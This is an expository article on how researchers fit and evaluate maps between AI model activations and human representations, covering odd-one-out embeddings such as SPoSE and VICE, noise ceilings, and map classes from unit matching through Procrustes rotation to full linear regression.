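# Learned maps between human cognitive representations and AI model representations

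## What a representation map compares, and why one is needed

A representation map is a function, learned from data, that converts an AI model's internal activity into a description of how people represent the same things, or the reverse. Researchers fit these maps to find out how similarly models and people organise the world. Accuracy alone does not show this, because a vision network may label photographs as accurately as a person does and still group the objects in them quite differently.

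In this field, a representation is the internal state that a human or artificial system uses to encode a stimulus or concept. *Mental Representation*, an encyclopedia entry by Martínez (2025), traces the idea to Aristotle, who compared perception to wax taking the imprint of a signet ring. Martínez separates the content of a representation (what it stands for) from its vehicle (the thing that carries the content, such as a pattern of neural firing). Brain scanners and software record vehicles. A forester can learn a tree's age from its rings even though nothing in the tree uses them for that purpose, and in the same way, recording a vehicle doesn't settle whether it stands for something to the system that contains it.

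Some cognitive scientists doubt that explanations need representations as often as the mainstream assumes. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to move at constant velocity, without internally calculating where it will land. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a survey across the three disciplines, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) take a pragmatic approach, treating internal responses as representations insofar as they play a representation-like role in the system's behaviour.

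### Two descriptions with no shared axes

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, with one number for each of its units. These numbers are the model activations for that photograph at that layer, and a researcher can record all of them exactly.

Nothing comparable is available for people, because experimenters can observe only the effects of a person's representation of a wolf. They may use an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, or they may record brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*). From such data researchers infer human latents, which are coordinates proposed to describe how people represent a set of items.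 In the example Muttenthaler and colleagues use, Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 kinds of object and derived 49 interpretable dimensions from them. A wolf is then represented by 49 numbers on the human side and perhaps a few thousand on the model's.

There is no given pairing between the entries of the two lists. The same holds for fMRI voxels (the small volumes into which a scan divides the brain) and for the electrodes in an animal's cortex. For example, suppose that people represent four things with two numbers, whether each is an animal and whether it is large, and that a model has two units, the first equal to "animal" plus "large" and the second to "animal" minus "large".

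| | Animal | Large | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Thimble | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Unit 1 gives a mouse and a bus the same value, and a search for a single "animal" unit would find none. The model still contains all the information, and a representation map made of two formulas recovers it. Half the sum of the two units equals "animal" for every row, and half their difference equals "large".

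Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two sides without a map. It computes the distance between every pair of items within each system, then correlates the two tables of distances. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used RSA because the units of its brain recordings, behavioural data and networks did not correspond. In the invented example, every distance between the model's rows is √2 times the human distance, so the two tables correlate perfectly. But RSA produces a score rather than a map, so it cannot show which combination of units corresponds to "animal" or predict the human latents of a fifth object.

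RSA and maps can also give contradictory results. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and another with the proportions reversed. A regression from one to the other would show them to be identical, while RSA would show them to be very dissimilar, even though they carry the same information. Which result is more useful depends on whether the researcher cares about what information is present or how much of the system's activity it takes up. The choice of map matters in the same way, because a rotation can remove fewer differences between systems than an arbitrary linear function can.

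### The procedure

One experiment in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) is a simple example of the usual steps. The human data were four participants' brain responses to photographs, 1,000 of which all four had seen. The researchers ran the same photographs through several vision networks and saved the activations from one part of each network. They then used ridge regression to fit a map from activations to brain responses on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%.

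Ridge regression looks for a table of weights. Write X for the activations (one row per photograph, one column per unit) and Y for the brain responses (one row per photograph, one column per measured response). The method picks the weights B that minimise

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without this penalty, a network with more units than there are photographs could usually reproduce the fitting data exactly, including the noise, so an exact fit would mean very little.

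The score comes from the photographs that played no part in the fitting. Here it was the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a measured response, ŷ the map's prediction and ȳ the average response. A perfect map scores 1, and a map no better than guessing the average scores 0. Repeating the exercise for each network gives a ranking. The test on unseen items is indispensable: Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that in high-dimensional spaces some non-linear function can probably carry almost any set of representations onto any other.

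Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the same person's recordings vary from one viewing to the next and people differ from one another. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that variation, and compare models' scores with it. Some also drop the least reliable data beforehand.

The behavioural version works the same way, but uses people's choices of the odd one out among three items instead of brain responses. The map adjusts the model's activations so that the two items people leave together tend to have the most similar activations. The score is the share of unseen triplets for which the model's odd one out matches people's choice.

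Every step involves choices that can change the result, and the choice of stimuli may mislead the most. Shape and texture go together in natural photographs, so a network that relies on texture can look much like a person who relies on shape. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a similar problem in language, where neurons in BERT, an early language model, appeared to encode song titles in one dataset and the dates of historical events in another. They recommend mixing natural stimuli with controlled ones that separate such features, and testing on whole categories left out of the fitting.

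### A shared vocabulary

Three disciplines developed these methods largely independently and gave the same ideas different names. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* was an attempt to create a common language. It breaks a study into five components. The table shows these components for an odd-one-out comparison between people and a vision network.

| Component | Notation | In the odd-one-out study |
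|---|---|---|
| Data | s₁, …, sₙ | Triplets of images drawn from 1,854 objects |
| Systems | f and g | The network, and a "representative" person who stands for all the participants |
| Measurements | X and Y | Activations from the network's penultimate layer, and people's choices |
| Embeddings | V and W | Similarities between the network's transformed activations, and the choices as they are |
| Alignment function | δ(V, W) | The mismatch between the choices that the network's similarities make likely and the choices people made |

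Pooling choices across participants treats them as one representative person. This assumption is somewhat doubtful, because people differ even in how they represent common animals, and the pooled data may combine several distinct sets of human data.

In this scheme, a representation map is what Muttenthaler and colleagues call a representational transformation. The researcher freezes the model and fits an additional function h, with adjustable parameters Ω, to minimize δ(h(V), W). Representational fine-tuning instead changes the model's own parameters.

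The framework also distinguishes symmetric alignment functions, which give the same value whichever system comes first, from directional ones, such as regression from model activations to human data. If a model contained everything in the human latents and much more, the map from model to human would score well and the reverse map would score badly.

Finally, the framework includes three objectives. Measuring means determining how similar two systems are, as when Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in monkeys and humans. Bridging means bringing two systems into a common space. For example, O'Connell and Chun translated different people's fMRI responses into the activations of one network so that they could average them across people. Increasing similarity means changing at least one system to make it more like the other.

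### Why researchers want the comparison

Locke asked whether two people might see different colours when they look at the same thing, and psychologists still ask whether speakers of different languages, or children and adults, represent the world in the same way. Researchers can ask the same question about neural networks, whose internal activations they can inspect. If a network's activations predict human judgements well, the network becomes a possible explanation of how people make those judgements, and neuroscientists can compare several such networks on the same brain recordings.

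Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, has the opposite problem. Mineault and colleagues note that its practitioners can read and edit every weight and activation in a network, whereas neuroscientists have near-complete single-neuron recordings only for a roundworm and the zebrafish. But the weights and activations don't come with labels for what they represent. A map to human latents could provide some by tying directions in activation space to dimensions that people can name.

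AI safety is a third motive. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reviews eight proposals for making AI safer using neuroscience, and several depend on maps of this kind. One is to build "sensory digital twins", networks trained to predict how neurons respond to any stimulus, and to learn from them why biological vision is so hard to fool. Another is to apply neuroscience's analytical tools to interpretability. The proposal closest to this subject is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data, or on rich behavioural data such as similarity judgements. Its appeal is that behaviour shows what someone decided but often not how they decided it. Mineault and colleagues suggest that latents measured from the brain could help with moral judgement, with intuitions that people cannot put into words, and with states such as intent or duplicity, where the mismatch between inner state and behaviour is what matters.

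The evidence for that proposal was thin when they reviewed it in 2024. Fine-tuning speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories had improved the models on tasks that require understanding meaning. An attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI data from moral decisions had produced null results, possibly because of a lack of data, and they knew of no clear demonstration directly relevant to safety. For brain data to be worth collecting, they reasoned, the recordings must either contain something that behaviour cannot reveal or provide more information for the money. Overt behaviour conveys around 10 bits per second, by one estimate they cite. The best fMRI result in their survey reached about 7, and the best result from electrodes implanted in the cortex reached about 13. Behavioural data are also far cheaper to collect, which partly explains why so much of this work relies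 on judgements.

### Three uses of a map

People put a fitted map to three uses, and the evidence that each needs is different.

Prediction is the least demanding goal. A researcher may want a model to stand in for human participants and estimate how similar people would find two images that nobody has rated. The estimates only need to be accurate on new items of the kind the researcher intends to use, even if the model doesn't reach them the way people do.

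A map can also be used to change a model. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) built a teacher model using human odd-one-out judgements, then used it to generate a much larger set of human-like judgements for fine-tuning other vision models. According to Mineault and colleagues, the fine-tuned models agreed better with human similarity judgements, learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of data. This use of a map is judged by those gains, which would be just as real if the human data had only acted as a helpful constraint on training.

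*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) claims that models and people represent things alike, in the sense that studies of brains, behaviour and models collectively uncover a shared geometry. The claim rests partly on an analysis by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from people and from two models that are now several generations old, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

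This third claim needs more evidence than the first two because a map can fit well even if the claim is false. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain the basic reason with a programming analogy. Quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list through quite different steps, and two systems can likewise produce identical behaviour from different representations. A flexible map adds to the problem because it produces part of the agreement itself. Very different models may then fit about equally well, and the best-fitting one may not be the right one, a point made in the subtitle of *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025). Mineault and colleagues cite a case in which two networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English, predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well, even though the listeners were presumably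 not translating from German.

Even if a single candidate fit best, two problems would remain. First, a map can pick out a direction in the model that carries information no later layer uses. Second, the human latents come from a statistical procedure, and researchers dispute whether people use anything like them. How much a fit to those latents can show depends, to begin with, on how researchers obtain them.

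## How human latents are inferred from judgements and recordings

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of dissimilarities into a map. The psychologist Roger Shepard published an influential version of it in 1962. A researcher starts with a number dᵢⱼ for every pair of items, which records how different people find them, and looks for a point xᵢ for each item so that the distances between points match those numbers. In the simplest version, the best points are the ones that minimise

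Σ (dᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)²,

summed over all pairs. Shepard showed that the numbers don't need to be on any particular scale. If people can only rank the pairs from most to least alike, the ranking still pins down the points quite closely, provided there are enough items.

Dissimilarities can also come from response times instead of ratings. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched for an oddball in arrays of objects. The dissimilarity between two objects was the reciprocal of the response time, so a pair that people told apart in half a second counted as twice as different as a pair that took a full second. Multidimensional scaling then used the dissimilarities for all 496 pairs of 32 objects to place the objects on a two-dimensional plot, where objects that were hard to tell apart were close together.

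The horizontal axis of such a plot may mean nothing. A table of distances between cities is enough to draw a map of a country, but not to tell which way is north or whether the map is mirrored. The method also needs a lot of data, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. For example, 1,854 objects form about 1.7 million pairs.

### The odd-one-out choice model

Another problem with direct similarity ratings is that one person's "7 out of 10" may be another's "5". The odd-one-out task avoids this by asking only for a choice. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) gives a second reason to prefer the task. Someone deciding which of several objects is most like a flamingo may focus on the flamingo's most prominent feature, perhaps its colour, and ignore everything else. With three objects and no reference, a single feature is less likely to settle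 all three comparisons. The paper presents this as speculation, but it explains why researchers who want many dimensions like the task.

To get from choices to coordinates, researchers assume that each object has a list of numbers, x, and that the similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

Two objects are therefore similar if they both have high values on the same dimensions. The probability that a person picks k as the odd one out, leaving i and j together, is

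p(k is odd) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

This is a softmax over the three pairs. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the three probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "decorative", and that a cat is (1.5, 0.5), a dog (1.5, 0) and a candelabra (0, 1.5). The similarities are 2.25 for cat and dog, 0.75 for cat and candelabra, and 0 for dog and candelabra. According to the formula, 75% of people would pick the candelabra, 17% the dog and 8% the cat.

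In practice, researchers know the choices and have to infer the coordinates. A computer starts from arbitrary coordinates, calculates how probable they make the choices people made, and adjusts them to raise that probability. Some versions divide every similarity by a "temperature" before taking the exponential. A higher temperature brings the three probabilities closer to a third each, and *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* used this to make simulated choices as variable as human ones.

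### The THINGS data and the embeddings fitted to them

Most work in this area relies on one collection of odd-one-out judgements about photographs from THINGS, a database covering 1,854 kinds of concrete object that have an English name. The experiments used one photograph of each kind. The 49 dimensions were derived from the first release, which contained 1.46 million choices by 5,301 online workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) expanded the collection to about 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people and added brain recordings.

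Even this is a small sample, because 1,854 objects make just over a billion possible triplets, and the 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. The approach works only because each object keeps the same coordinates in every triplet. A choice about a wolf, a spoon and a lamp therefore also helps to predict how people will compare the wolf with a sheep and a bus. In the fitting data, each triplet has only one answer, from one person, which is why researchers pool the participants.

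Zheng, Hebart and colleagues developed the first of the two standard methods, Sparse Positive object Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). It looks for the table of coordinates X, with one row per object, that minimises

−log p(choices | X) + λ Σ |Xᵢⱼ|, with every Xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The first term is small when X makes the observed choices probable. The second penalises every departure from zero, so the coordinates end up sparse, meaning that most objects are near zero on most dimensions. Researchers choose λ by checking predictions on choices they held back. Together, the penalty and the ban on negative numbers amount to an exponential prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any choices, that small coordinates are common and larger ones steadily rarer.

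Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the fitted coordinates did not have that distribution. On the two most important dimensions, many objects had a value of zero and the rest were spread widely. Their method, Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE), therefore uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes a narrow bell curve centred on zero with a much wider one. This separates whether a dimension applies to an object from how strongly it applies. VICE also estimates the uncertainty of each coordinate and drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects are confidently above zero, whereas SPoSE relies on a threshold that the researcher sets by hand.

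The table compares the two methods on the first THINGS release. Reproducibility is the average share of dimensions that had a close match (correlation above 0.8) when the researchers repeated the fit from different starting points.

| | SPoSE | VICE |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| Average number of dimensions | 52 | 44 |
| Reproducibility | 81% | 87% |

The prior makes almost no difference to prediction with all the data, but it makes a large difference with only 5% of the data, where SPoSE predicted only slightly better than guessing and VICE remained far above chance. The small-data result is relevant to most psychology experiments, which are much smaller than THINGS.

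The approach also works beyond objects. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied a similar procedure to 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, with labels such as "green" and "repetitive".

### Why the prior determines the axes

The compass problem from multidimensional scaling returns here in a form that matters more, because researchers give the dimensions names. Write Y for the table of coordinates. All the similarities in the choice model are entries of YYᵀ. Now rotate the coordinates by multiplying Y by a matrix R. For any rotation, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so

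(YR)(YR)ᵀ = Y RRᵀ Yᵀ = YYᵀ.

The similarities are the same as before, and so is the probability of every choice. No number of odd-one-out judgements, however large, can favour Y over YR. Here are the three objects from the earlier example before and after a 45° rotation:

| | Animal | Decorative | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 0 | 1.06 | −1.06 |
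| Candelabra | 0 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The rotation leaves all three similarities unchanged (the inner product of cat and dog is still 2.25). But the first rotated axis is a mixture of "animal" and "decorative" that nobody would have a name for.

SPoSE rules this version out because it contains negative numbers. In this example, non-negativity is enough to fix the axes, apart from their order. The dog and the candelabra have a similarity of zero, and two lists of non-negative numbers can have an inner product of zero only if no dimension is above zero in both. In real data, most objects have something in common with most others, and a small rotation may leave every number positive. The sparsity penalty then determines which version is chosen. In the example, the penalty is lower for the original columns, whose absolute values sum to 5, than for the rotated columns, whose absolute values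 sum to about 6.4.

The judgements determine the similarities only up to an additive constant, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The prior determines the axes. It is plausible for a property like "made of metal", which an object either has to some degree or lacks. It is less natural for a property that runs between two opposites, such as hot and cold, because a non-negative embedding has to split that property into two dimensions if zero is to mean "neither".

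People can look at the objects with the highest values on a SPoSE dimension and agree on what it is about. This is evidence that the axes are easy to interpret, but the constraints were there to make them so. It doesn't show that people use those axes when they choose, and a different prior might produce other axes that are just as easy to name. Researchers can ignore this problem when they score a model on its choices, because rotating the human latents doesn't change any choices. But if they want to know whether a model has a direction for "made of metal", they are comparing the model with an axis that came partly from the prior.

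### Noise ceilings and why they differ

Almost everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. This disagreement sets the noise ceiling, which researchers estimated for THINGS by collecting repeated answers to 1,000 triplets.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, cite an accuracy ceiling of 67.22% ± 1.04%, based on 25 answers to each triplet. The VICE paper gives 67.3%. The best possible predictor would always give the majority answer, so such a ceiling is the average share of answers that match the majority. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* gives 67.8%, based on about 30 answers per triplet and a leave-one-out rule that compares each person's answer with the majority of the others.

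The rules can give quite different results when opinion is closely divided. Suppose ten people split 5–4–1. The majority answer matches five of them, or 50%. Under the leave-one-out rule, removing one of the five produces a 4–4 tie, so each of the five counts as half a match. The other five people never match, so the result is 25%. If the split is 7–2–1, both rules give 70%.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used the two rules as lower and upper bounds. Ten people judged which of two sentences was more likely. The researchers predicted each person's choice from the votes of the other nine for the lower bound, and from all ten votes for the upper bound. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) did the same for graded judgements, using average ranks instead of votes.

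The difference between the THINGS figures is more likely to come from different sets of answers than from the rule. Leaving out a person's own answer can lower the score but never raise it, so the leave-one-out figure could not be the higher of the two if both used the same answers. The gap of about half a percentage point is also well within the stated margin of error.

Guessing scores 33.3%, so an accuracy of 63.8% is about 90% of the way from chance to the ceiling of 67.3%. This ceiling applies only to predictions that are the same for everyone, so a model given the respondent's identity could in principle exceed it.

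For brain recordings the ceiling is usually a correlation. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) defines it, for a single viewing, as the correlation between the recorded signal and the signal without noise. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling from repeated viewings. If the noise is independent of the signal, with variances N and V respectively, the ceiling for an average of n viewings is

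√[V / (V + N/n)].

When signal and noise are equally strong, a perfect model's predictions would have an expected correlation of about 0.71 with the recording from one viewing and 0.89 with an average of four. A model's raw score can therefore rise a lot just because the researchers averaged more viewings.

### How many dimensions there are

SPoSE found 49 dimensions in the first THINGS release and 66 in the full set of choices, which suggests that the number depends partly on the amount of data. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, question whether there is a small set of dimensions at all.

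Principal component analysis of the 66-dimensional embedding rotates the coordinates so that the objects vary as much as possible along the first axis, as much as possible of what remains along the second, and so on. The variance followed a power law, declining smoothly in proportion to a power of the axis's rank, across all 66 axes. If people used only 30 dimensions, for example, it should have collapsed after the thirtieth. The SPoSE dimensions were also correlated with one another, so they don't represent 66 independent properties.

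Gauthaman and Bonner then analysed fMRI responses from three people who had each seen 8,640 images, counting only variance that two people shared and that held up on images left out of the analysis. They found reliable signal along roughly 1,000 dimensions throughout the visual cortex, and the number of voxels limited how many they could detect. The brain responses shared more dimensions with the behavioural embedding in later visual areas than in the earliest one.

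The result for the brain is much stronger than the result for behaviour. An embedding with 66 columns cannot have more than 66 components, and Gauthaman and Bonner say only that they expect the pattern to continue well beyond 66 if someone relaxes the sparsity and positivity constraints. The interpretable embeddings already predict choices to within about four percentage points of the ceiling, so further dimensions can improve predictions on this task only slightly. According to the VICE paper, between 6 and 11 dimensions account for most of SPoSE's predictive performance for any one object.

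The two sides may be measuring different things. Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 are usually very different from one another, and a few dozen broad properties are enough to tell a suit from a flamingo. Telling one kind of terrier from another requires finer distinctions that random triplets rarely test. The 49 or 66 dimensions are best understood as the number needed to predict this task from this amount of data, so a model with many more dimensions isn't necessarily less human-like.

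### What brain recordings supply

Brain recordings provide coordinates without a choice model, since each voxel or sensor gives one number per image. fMRI shows where activity occurs to within a few millimetres, but it measures changes in blood oxygen that take seconds to develop. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head and can track activity from one millisecond to the next, but it locates that activity much less precisely. Intracranial electrodes are precise in both space and time, but they can be used only in patients who need them for medical reasons, and they record only where surgeons have placed them.

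All of these methods cover few people in great depth. The fMRI part of THINGS had three volunteers, and the MEG experiment had four, who saw more than 27,000 photographs. A newer dataset, *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*, has four participants, who each completed 33 to 36 sessions with 4,320 of the images.

Researchers can analyse the recordings on their own or together with the behavioural dimensions. *Examining Similarity Structure* reviews work by Edelman and colleagues, who applied multidimensional scaling to patterns of fMRI activity and found that the resulting space closely resembled one derived from similarity judgements. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used the THINGS dimensions to predict the fMRI responses. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the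 human brain* took a similar approach with MEG to trace when each dimension affects the signal. One difficulty with combining judgements and recordings is that the judgements concern one photograph per object, so the embedding has a single set of values for nail polish, whatever the colour of the bottle in the photograph shown during the recording.

Judgements and recordings agree only partly. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compared people's judgements of objects with activity in the inferotemporal cortex for the same objects. The two were correlated overall and within most categories, with a correlation of 0.60 for images of human faces and bodies combined. But there was no evidence of a correlation within human faces alone, animal faces or animal bodies. Human brain patterns were also more similar to monkey brain patterns than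 to human judgements. A model that fits one kind of human data well may therefore fit the other badly.

### Human latents built from a network's features

All the methods so far produce human latents without using an AI model. An extension of reverse correlation uses one. In the original technique, people look at random visual noise after the experimenter tells them that half of the images contain a hidden letter. Averaging the images in which they report seeing the letter gives a rough picture of what they were looking for. This works for an "s", which always has roughly the same pixels, but not for a dog, which can appear in any position, colour or pose.

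Researchers got round this by randomising the features of a vision network instead of the pixels:

1. They drew random values for features in the network's intermediate layers and optimised an image until it produced those values. The result was a jumble of textures and parts with no clear object in it.
2. Participants wrote down up to three things they saw in each image.
3. A word embedding, which gives words with related meanings similar lists of numbers, converted the answers into coordinates.
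4. The researchers estimated linear associations between those coordinates and the network's features.
5. For any word, they could then calculate the associated feature values and generate an image from them.

New participants viewed the images and chose between the right label and a random one. They recognised 270 of 350 concepts at above-chance rates. When participants had to come up with their own labels, the most common answer was correct for 37 of 100 concepts. The images also differed from those the network produced for the same concepts without human data, so they reflected the human data as well as the network.

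In this case, the human latents are values of a network's features, so they cannot capture any aspect of how people picture a dog that the network has no feature for. The word embedding seems less limiting, because leaving it out changed little for the words participants used most often. Comparing these latents with the same network would favor the network, so a fair test would need human data from another source.

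## What each kind of map can and cannot change

To fit a map, a researcher chooses a map class, which is the set of functions the map may come from, and finds the function in that class that brings the model closest to the human data. If some function in the class can remove a difference, that difference has no effect on the score. Choosing a class therefore means deciding which differences between a model and a person shouldn't count. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) argues that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave a representation equivalent for the purpose at hand. Most researchers agree that reordering the units is such a change, because their numbering is arbitrary, but they disagree about which other changes qualify.

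In an invented example, model 1 represents objects by how green and how animate they are. Model 2 uses the same two features but halves the greenness values and doubles the animacy values.

| | Model 1: green | Model 1: animate | Model 2: green | Model 2: animate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lizard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In Model 1, the inner products are 1 for leaf and lizard, 0.25 for lizard and dog, and 0 for leaf and dog. The odd-one-out choice formula, at a temperature of 1, gives the dog a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.25 + e⁰), or about 0.54, of being the odd one out. In Model 2, the first two inner products are swapped, so the leaf has that probability instead. Model 1 groups the lizard with the leaf because both are green, and Model 2 groups it with the dog because both are animals.

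### Matching units

The strictest class only allows the map to reorder the units. If X holds the model's activations and Y the other system's responses, with one row per item and one column per unit, the best match is the one that minimises

‖XP − Y‖²,

where P is a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that shuffles the columns of X. Standard algorithms find the best P without trying every possible order. A good fit would be strong evidence of similarity, because it would mean that each unit in one system has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same items by the same amount.

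But this only works if both systems have the same number of units, and a model may have thousands where the human side has 49 latents. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, got round this by treating the match as a shipping problem. Each of the Nₓ units on one side has 1/Nₓ of a load to send, and each of the Nᵧ units on the other side has to receive 1/Nᵧ. The soft matching distance d is given by the cheapest plan:

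d² = min Σ Tᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where Tᵢⱼ is the amount sent from unit i to unit j, and xᵢ and yⱼ are their responses to all the items.

The requirement that every unit takes part matters because, if each unit were matched only to its best partner, a large network would look similar to almost everything. Khosla and Williams give an example of two small networks whose units are uncorrelated, and a third network that contains both sets of units. Under best-partner matching, each small network matches the third perfectly, even though the small networks have nothing in common. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5 against the third.

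They also tested whether a network's individual units are worth matching. In pairs of trained vision networks, they gradually rotated the activations of one network and recalculated the score. The score fell as the rotation increased, even when the two networks had different architectures or training images. They suggest this happens because a network applies its nonlinear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) to each unit separately, so some sets of axes suit that function better than others. A map class that ignores rotations therefore discards the choice of axes, which independently trained networks partly share.

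Even strict matching can miss the difference between Models 1 and 2. Soft matching has a second version, based on correlations, that first puts every unit on the same scale. Greenness in Model 1 correlates perfectly with greenness in Model 2, and animacy with animacy, so the score is a perfect 1 even though the models make different choices.

### Rotation

The next class allows any rotation or reflection. Finding the best one is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

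minimise ‖XQ − Y‖² subject to QᵀQ = I.

Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Q doesn't appear in the first two terms, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace as large as possible. To find it, the researcher computes the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which splits the matrix into two orthogonal matrices, U and V, and a diagonal matrix Σ of non-negative numbers. The solution is

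Q = UVᵀ,

and the smallest squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the entries of Σ. Researchers usually subtract each column's average first and give both systems the same overall size. If one system has fewer columns, they can add columns of zeros to it or reduce the other with principal component analysis.

A rotation preserves every distance and angle between items. A good Procrustes fit therefore means that the two systems have the same geometry, though their individual units may not correspond. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, after suitable normalisation, the Procrustes distance limits the average difference in how simple decoders behave when they read information from the two systems.

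Another advantage of the Procrustes distance is that it obeys the triangle inequality, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) shows. Two models that are both close to the human data therefore cannot be far from each other, which regression scores don't guarantee.

Rotations are useful for aligning two sets of coordinates, but they cannot improve a model's odd-one-out choices, because they leave every inner product unchanged. After any rotation, Model 1 still picks the dog as the odd one out with probability 0.54.

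### A separate weight for each feature

A diagonal map multiplies each feature by its own weight. Weights of 0.5 for greenness and 2 for animacy turn Model 1's coordinates into Model 2's, and the leaf becomes the odd one out with probability 0.54.

Psychologists had a use for such weights long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In Robert Nosofsky's models of categorisation from the 1980s, the distance between two items is

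dᵢⱼ = c [Σ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|ʳ]^(1/r),

where wₖ is the attention a person pays to dimension k, c sets the overall scale and r determines how the dimensions combine. Attending to colour stretches the space along the colour dimension, so that differences in colour matter more. The underlying coordinates stay the same, and only the weights change from task to task.

This is a good argument for fitting weights. If people happen to attend to animacy in an experiment, Model 1 could correctly describe how they represent the three objects and still predict the wrong choice. Penalising Model 1 for that error would confuse the representation with how people use it in one task.

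The argument works only if the model's features are dimensions that people can attend to, and a network's units may not be. Suppose a network contains Model 1's features rotated by 45°, so that each unit mixes greenness and animacy. If u and v are the squares of the two units' weights, the similarity of leaf and lizard is 0.75u + 0.25v, and that of lizard and dog is 0.375u − 0.125v. Squares cannot be negative, so the first similarity is larger unless both weights are zero. No choice of weights can make the leaf the most likely odd one out, although the network contains the same information as Model 1. A poor fit under this class may therefore mean only that the units are the wrong axes.

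A good fit has the opposite problem, because it cannot distinguish Model 1 from Model 2. Suppose Model 2's features for every object are Model 1's with greenness halved and animacy doubled. If Model 1 fits some human data best with weights a and b, Model 2 reaches the same coordinates with weights 2a and b/2. The two fitted models then give the same probability for every triplet, including triplets of new objects, whatever people choose and however many choices there are. Without a map, a single question about the leaf, the lizard and the dog would distinguish the models if enough people answered it.

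The table shows how much of the variation in Model 2's coordinates the best map from Model 1 explains, after subtracting each feature's average.

| Map class | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 60% |
| Rotation | 71% |
| A weight for each feature | 100% |
| Any linear map | 100% |

### Linear maps

A linear map can also mix features. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that rotations and separate weights can together produce any invertible linear map. In effect, a full linear map rotates the axes and then weights each one, so it would still work on the rotated version of Model 1.

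Researchers can limit this freedom by restricting the map to a few output dimensions. A low-rank map from 1,000 units to 10 dimensions has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,000 for a diagonal map and a million for a full one. The low-rank map keeps 10 combinations of the units and discards everything else. If it fits well, a few directions in the model are enough to account for the human data, although the model may contain many others that people ignore.

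*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* compared these options for 20 vision networks on the THINGS choices. Average accuracy was lowest with no map, higher with a diagonal map, higher still with a 10-dimensional map, and highest with a full linear map. With the full map, several networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

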